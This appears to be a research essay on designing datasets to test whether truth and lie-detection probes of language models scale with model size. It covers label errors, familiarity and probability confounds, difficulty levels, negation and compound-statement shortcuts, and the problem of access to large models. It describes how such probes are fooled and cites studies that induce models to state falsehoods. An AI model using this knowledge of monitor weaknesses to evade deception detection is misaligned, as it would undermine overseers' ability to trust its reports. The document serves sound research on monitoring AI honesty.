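Wu and Wei carefully built their truth dataset from a public database. They made false statements by replacing a subject's correct object with another subject's object. The result is certain to be false only if the original subject has just one correct object, so they chose 38 relations for which this is nearly always the case. They dropped one relation because they could assign false objects to only 758 of its 1,657 subjects. For the other 37, they took every label from the database, so no language model wrote or judged a statement.

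The dataset holds whole relations out of training, and it excludes facts whose subject and object share a word, as well as 1.9 million entities without a reliable name. Its subjects are sampled from ten bands of fame so that well-known ones don't dominate, with at most 30,000 subjects per relation.

Some of the labels are still doubtful. Wu and Wei drew three test pairs at random, and one has "Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to Russell Edward Brand" as its true statement. Hudson is the singer Katy Perry, who divorced Brand in 2012. The false version names Mitzi Green as the spouse. Both statements are now false, so a model that encodes the divorce may not rank either one higher, while a model that encodes only the wedding would get the pair right. Enough pairs like this could produce a false reversal. Party membership, ownership and record labels can also change, and putting a date in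 each statement would prevent the problem.

Other relations allow more than one correct answer. The template "{h} speaks the language {t}" produces a wrong label if a person speaks two languages, the database lists only one, and the other is used as the replacement. Dropping such relations would be safer.

Common objects can also reveal the label. Suppose 60% of the people in the sports relation play football. Football then appears in 60% of the true statements but at most 40% of the false ones, because only the other 40% of people can be falsely paired with it. A model could do better than chance on athletes it has never encountered by treating the most common sport as the most likely. Removing this cue requires each object to appear equally often in true and false statements, which is possible only if no object is correct for more than half the subjects.

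The dataset has two known faults that would be simple to fix. The test relations for given names and subclasses contain spelling cues, so researchers could leave them out or report them separately. The dataset also doesn't record which facts each model knows. Wu and Wei filtered facts by whether a model knew them only for their sycophancy data, using one small model.

### A record of what each model knows

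Such a record would involve asking every model about every fact several times. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) sampled five answers to each question from each model in its ordinary assistant role, and discarded questions on which the model disagreed with the correct answer. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026, asked Gemma-3-27B several hundred trivia questions five times each. It kept 60 that the model always got right and 60 that the model always got wrong.

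A model can make the same guess five times, so repeating a question doesn't rule out guessing. On a yes-or-no question, that guess is right about half the time. Open-ended questions make lucky answers rarer, and asking each question in several different ways would catch some of those that remain. Recording the share of correct answers for each fact, instead of a pass or fail, would also help, since EleutherAI's method discards every fact that a model gets right only some of the time.

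Researchers using the record would still have to choose which facts to compare. Von Klinski and colleagues gave every model the same test by keeping only questions on which all three of their models behaved as intended. Across models from 0.5 billion to a trillion parameters, this approach would leave mostly facts that the smallest model knows, and the largest models would have little room to improve. Comparing neighbouring sizes on the facts that both know would avoid this problem, and a series of such comparisons could cover the whole range.

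Known and unknown facts also differ in ways that a classifier can detect. EleutherAI paired all 120 of its questions with the same reply, a claim not to know the answer. Other language models still separated the lies from the honest replies, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Simply checking whether one of these models could answer the question predicted lies better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. If true statements came mostly from known facts and false ones from unknown facts, a probe could do well by detecting familiarity. Keeping the true and false versions of each fact together prevents this.

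Familiarity could also mislead a probe during training. A probe trained on a model's own right and wrong answers might learn to detect whether the model knows an answer, instead of which answer is correct. *Inside-Out* (2025) gives this as the reason for training its probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, but doesn't test whether the problem occurs.

Researchers could also look for knowledge in the activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) presented models with a question and its candidate answers, and used their internal states to identify the answer they recognised as correct. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87 for facts the models knew, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for facts they didn't know and 0.25 for guessing. The method could find knowledge that a model fails to state. But using it to choose the test facts would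 be circular, because it would select facts whose truth is already readable from the activations.

### Difficulty levels

A single level of difficulty can't suit every model. The competition that EleutherAI entered had two validation sets. On one, a baseline that used only the conversation had an average AUROC of 0.96 across three models, which left little room for improvement. On the other, the same baseline scored between 0.53 and 0.61. A dataset with several levels of difficulty between these extremes would be more informative than either set.

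Poulis and colleagues made statements harder without requiring new knowledge. Their easiest factual statements give one city's location. Harder ones have the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and the hardest give counts for two countries from a list of six cities. All levels use the same facts about cities, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain higher error on the harder ones. Their arithmetic statements have one, two or three operations.

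One of the levels wasn't as hard as intended. Probes on statements that counted over only two cities behaved like probes on simple facts, which suggests that the models checked the two locations directly instead of counting. Researchers would need to confirm that each level is harder than the last in practice. They would also need longer lists and calculations for larger models, since Poulis and colleagues tested none above 9 billion parameters.

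A reasonable target is for every model to have at least one level where the probe error is between 0.05 and 0.20, and for models of neighbouring sizes to share such a level. The probes would then have room to improve with each increase in model size, and 0.5% of wrong labels would increase the error by at most a tenth of its value.

### Truth against probability and popular belief

A probe may detect probable text instead of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* lists this risk among the limitations of its truth probes. Using more probable false statements reduces the risk. *Inside-Out* uses wrong answers that the model generated, because the model often assigns low probability to wrong answers invented for a dataset. To compare model sizes, researchers could pool wrong answers from several models and test every model on the same pool.

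This wouldn't be enough for the largest models. The better a model has learned a fact, the higher the probability it usually assigns to the true version. Pairs in which the false version is more probable therefore become rarer as models improve, so the context has to make the false answer more probable.

Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests of this kind. In the first, the prompt contains a scoring rule that rewards false answers and several worked examples that follow it, which makes the model more likely to answer the next question incorrectly. In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so. In the third, the model must choose between giving the correct answer and following an instruction. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)", the correct sum in the wrong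 brackets, and "[11]", a wrong sum in the right brackets.

Each of the eight existing probes they tried failed at least one of these tests. A linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts and answers that conflicted with instructions. Such examples therefore belong in the training set as well as the test set. Otherwise, a flat trend across model sizes might mean only that the probe had learned to detect probability or obedience.

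Misconceptions need a separate set of questions. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote a few questions for each of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a phrenologist and a medieval physician. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed and refined more, until most characters had about 100. The researchers checked by hand that the model answered correctly as the ordinary assistant but not as the character. These questions are a useful start, but the researchers kept them only for models that already reject the falsehoods in their ordinary role. A test of whether larger models learn popular errors also needs misconceptions that some models accept, matched with surprising truths so that a probe can't succeed by treating everything surprising as true.

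### Negated, compound and held-out kinds

If every false statement is made by adding "not" to a true one, a probe can separate the two by detecting that word. Ying and colleagues used a language model to write more varied contradictions, then filtered them by hand. Their false versions of "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" include "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon" and "Water contains no hydrogen atoms". A good dataset would also include true negative statements, such as "Water contains no carbon atoms", so that negative wording appears equally often in true and false statements.

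Compound statements have a less obvious flaw. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses Marks and Tegmark's recipe for "and" statements, in which each half is true with probability 0.71, and makes each half of an "or" statement true with probability 0.29. But a probe that reads only the second half of an "and" statement can still do well. The second half is always true in a true statement, and is true in 41% of the false ones, which gives an AUROC of

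0.59 + 0.41 / 2 ≈ 0.79.

A probe that added up the truth of the two halves would score perfectly on "and" statements, and also on "or" statements, without combining the halves logically. A dataset can rule this out by joining the same two claims, exactly one of which is true, with "and" and with "or". "Both Paris is in France and Kobe is in Italy" is false, while "Either Paris is in France or Kobe is in Italy" is true. Both statements contain the same claims, so their labels differ only because of the connecting words.

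To measure generality, researchers would also have to leave whole kinds of statement out of training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) lists nine kinds they could use: comparisons, causes, conditionals, time order, quantities, definitions, negations, chains of inference and hedged claims. Training on eight and testing on the ninth, holding out each kind in turn, would give nine transfer scores per model. Hedged claims are the least suitable because it is often unclear whether a statement such as "Regular exercise probably improves sleep" is exactly true.

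### Sources of hard but certain labels

No source offers hard statements, certain labels and a pure test of stored knowledge at once.

| Source | Basis for the label | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A program computes the answer | Tests calculation more than knowledge, and allows shortcuts |
| Executed code | Running the program gives the output | Tests calculation, and the output may depend on software version or random numbers |
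| Machine-checked mathematics | A proof checker verifies a proof or disproof | The English wording may not match the formal statement, and models may have memorised famous theorems |
| Expert questions | Specialists choose the answer | Mistakes and ambiguity |
| Facts newer than the training data | Official records or several news reports | The model can't know them without help, and they are new only to some models |
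| Database facts | The database entry | Outdated entries and missing alternatives |

Arithmetic is the easiest way to meet the limit of 0.06% wrong labels, and a program can produce as many statements as a probe needs. The false answers require some care, because some can be ruled out without doing the full multiplication. For example, "37 × 46 = 1,703" must be false because 7 × 6 ends in 2. A better false answer is 1,792, which has the same last digit as the correct answer, 1,702, and the same remainder when divided by 9.

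Code provides harder calculations with labels of similar quality. But a probe usually reads the activation just after the statement, before the model has written any intermediate steps. A high error could mean that the model can't compute the program's result without those steps, even if it encodes truth well when it can compute the result. Asking the model for its answer without intermediate steps would help to distinguish this from poor truth encoding.

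False statements are the difficult part of building a mathematics dataset. Changing a condition in a theorem often makes it false but sometimes leaves it true, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that a statement is false. Each false statement therefore needs a checked disproof or a counterexample. The true and false statements should also have similar wording, because theorems that people considered worth proving may look different from altered ones.

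Facts newer than the training data would work best as a control. The training data can't include the winner of an election held after it was collected, so a probe on minimal pairs about such facts should have an AUROC of about 0.5. A clearly higher AUROC means the probe is using plausibility or wording. If AUROC on this control rises with model size, some of the larger models' advantage on ordinary facts may come from better predictions of what is plausible.

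The most practical dataset would combine dated database facts to measure stored knowledge, computed statements to provide difficulty, and recent facts as the control. Reporting results for each type separately would show whether an apparent plateau affects recall, calculation or both.

Researchers could reduce labeling errors by keeping only the statements on which a second database agrees with the first. If each database had 2% wrong labels and their errors were independent, about 0.04% of the remaining labels would be wrong. In practice, databases often copy from each other, so researchers would still have to check a random sample by hand.

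### Access to the largest models

Outsiders can train probes only on models whose developers release the weights or otherwise give access to activations. Some open models are large enough. Cooney and colleagues probed Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, which have a trillion parameters each. Their Apollo probe had balanced accuracies of 0.89 and 0.84 on these models, and their Did-You-Lie probe had 0.78 and 0.73. Both probes did better on the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, at 0.95 and 0.93. The models come from different families and the study includes no smaller Kimi models for comparison, so these results aren't evidence of a reversal.

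A series of four sizes from 100 billion to a trillion parameters would be a much better test, but none of the families that Wu and Wei fitted goes beyond 72 billion. Memory is another obstacle. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, and processing text requires more. Cooney and colleagues used 8-bit versions of several large models, including GLM-5 and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Rounding parameters to 8 bits may not affect probes much, but researchers should test this on a smaller model before comparing 8-bit and 16-bit results.

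For closed models, the developers would have to produce the results or cooperate with researchers who do. This is possible in principle, since Cooney and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers found that deception probes did poorly on Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku. As they point out, researchers can't separate the effect of capability from that of a model's other characteristics by testing only one model. Wei, one of the two researchers behind the size laws, works at Anthropic, but all 59 models in that study are open.

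A developer could publish useful results without revealing much about its models. It would need to report the probe error on each part of the dataset for at least four model sizes, the number of training labels, and the share of facts each model can recall. It could keep the parameter counts secret, because the ratios between model sizes would be enough to estimate a slope.

Developers could make such results more trustworthy by borrowing from the competition that EleutherAI entered. Teams submitted detectors that ran on the organisers' systems, with access to the models' activations but not to the internet. The organisers planned to decide the final ranking on unreleased test data. A developer could run an outside group's probe in the same way and return only its scores, while the outside group kept the labels. Keeping the labels hidden would also make the answers less likely to end up in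 the next model's training data.
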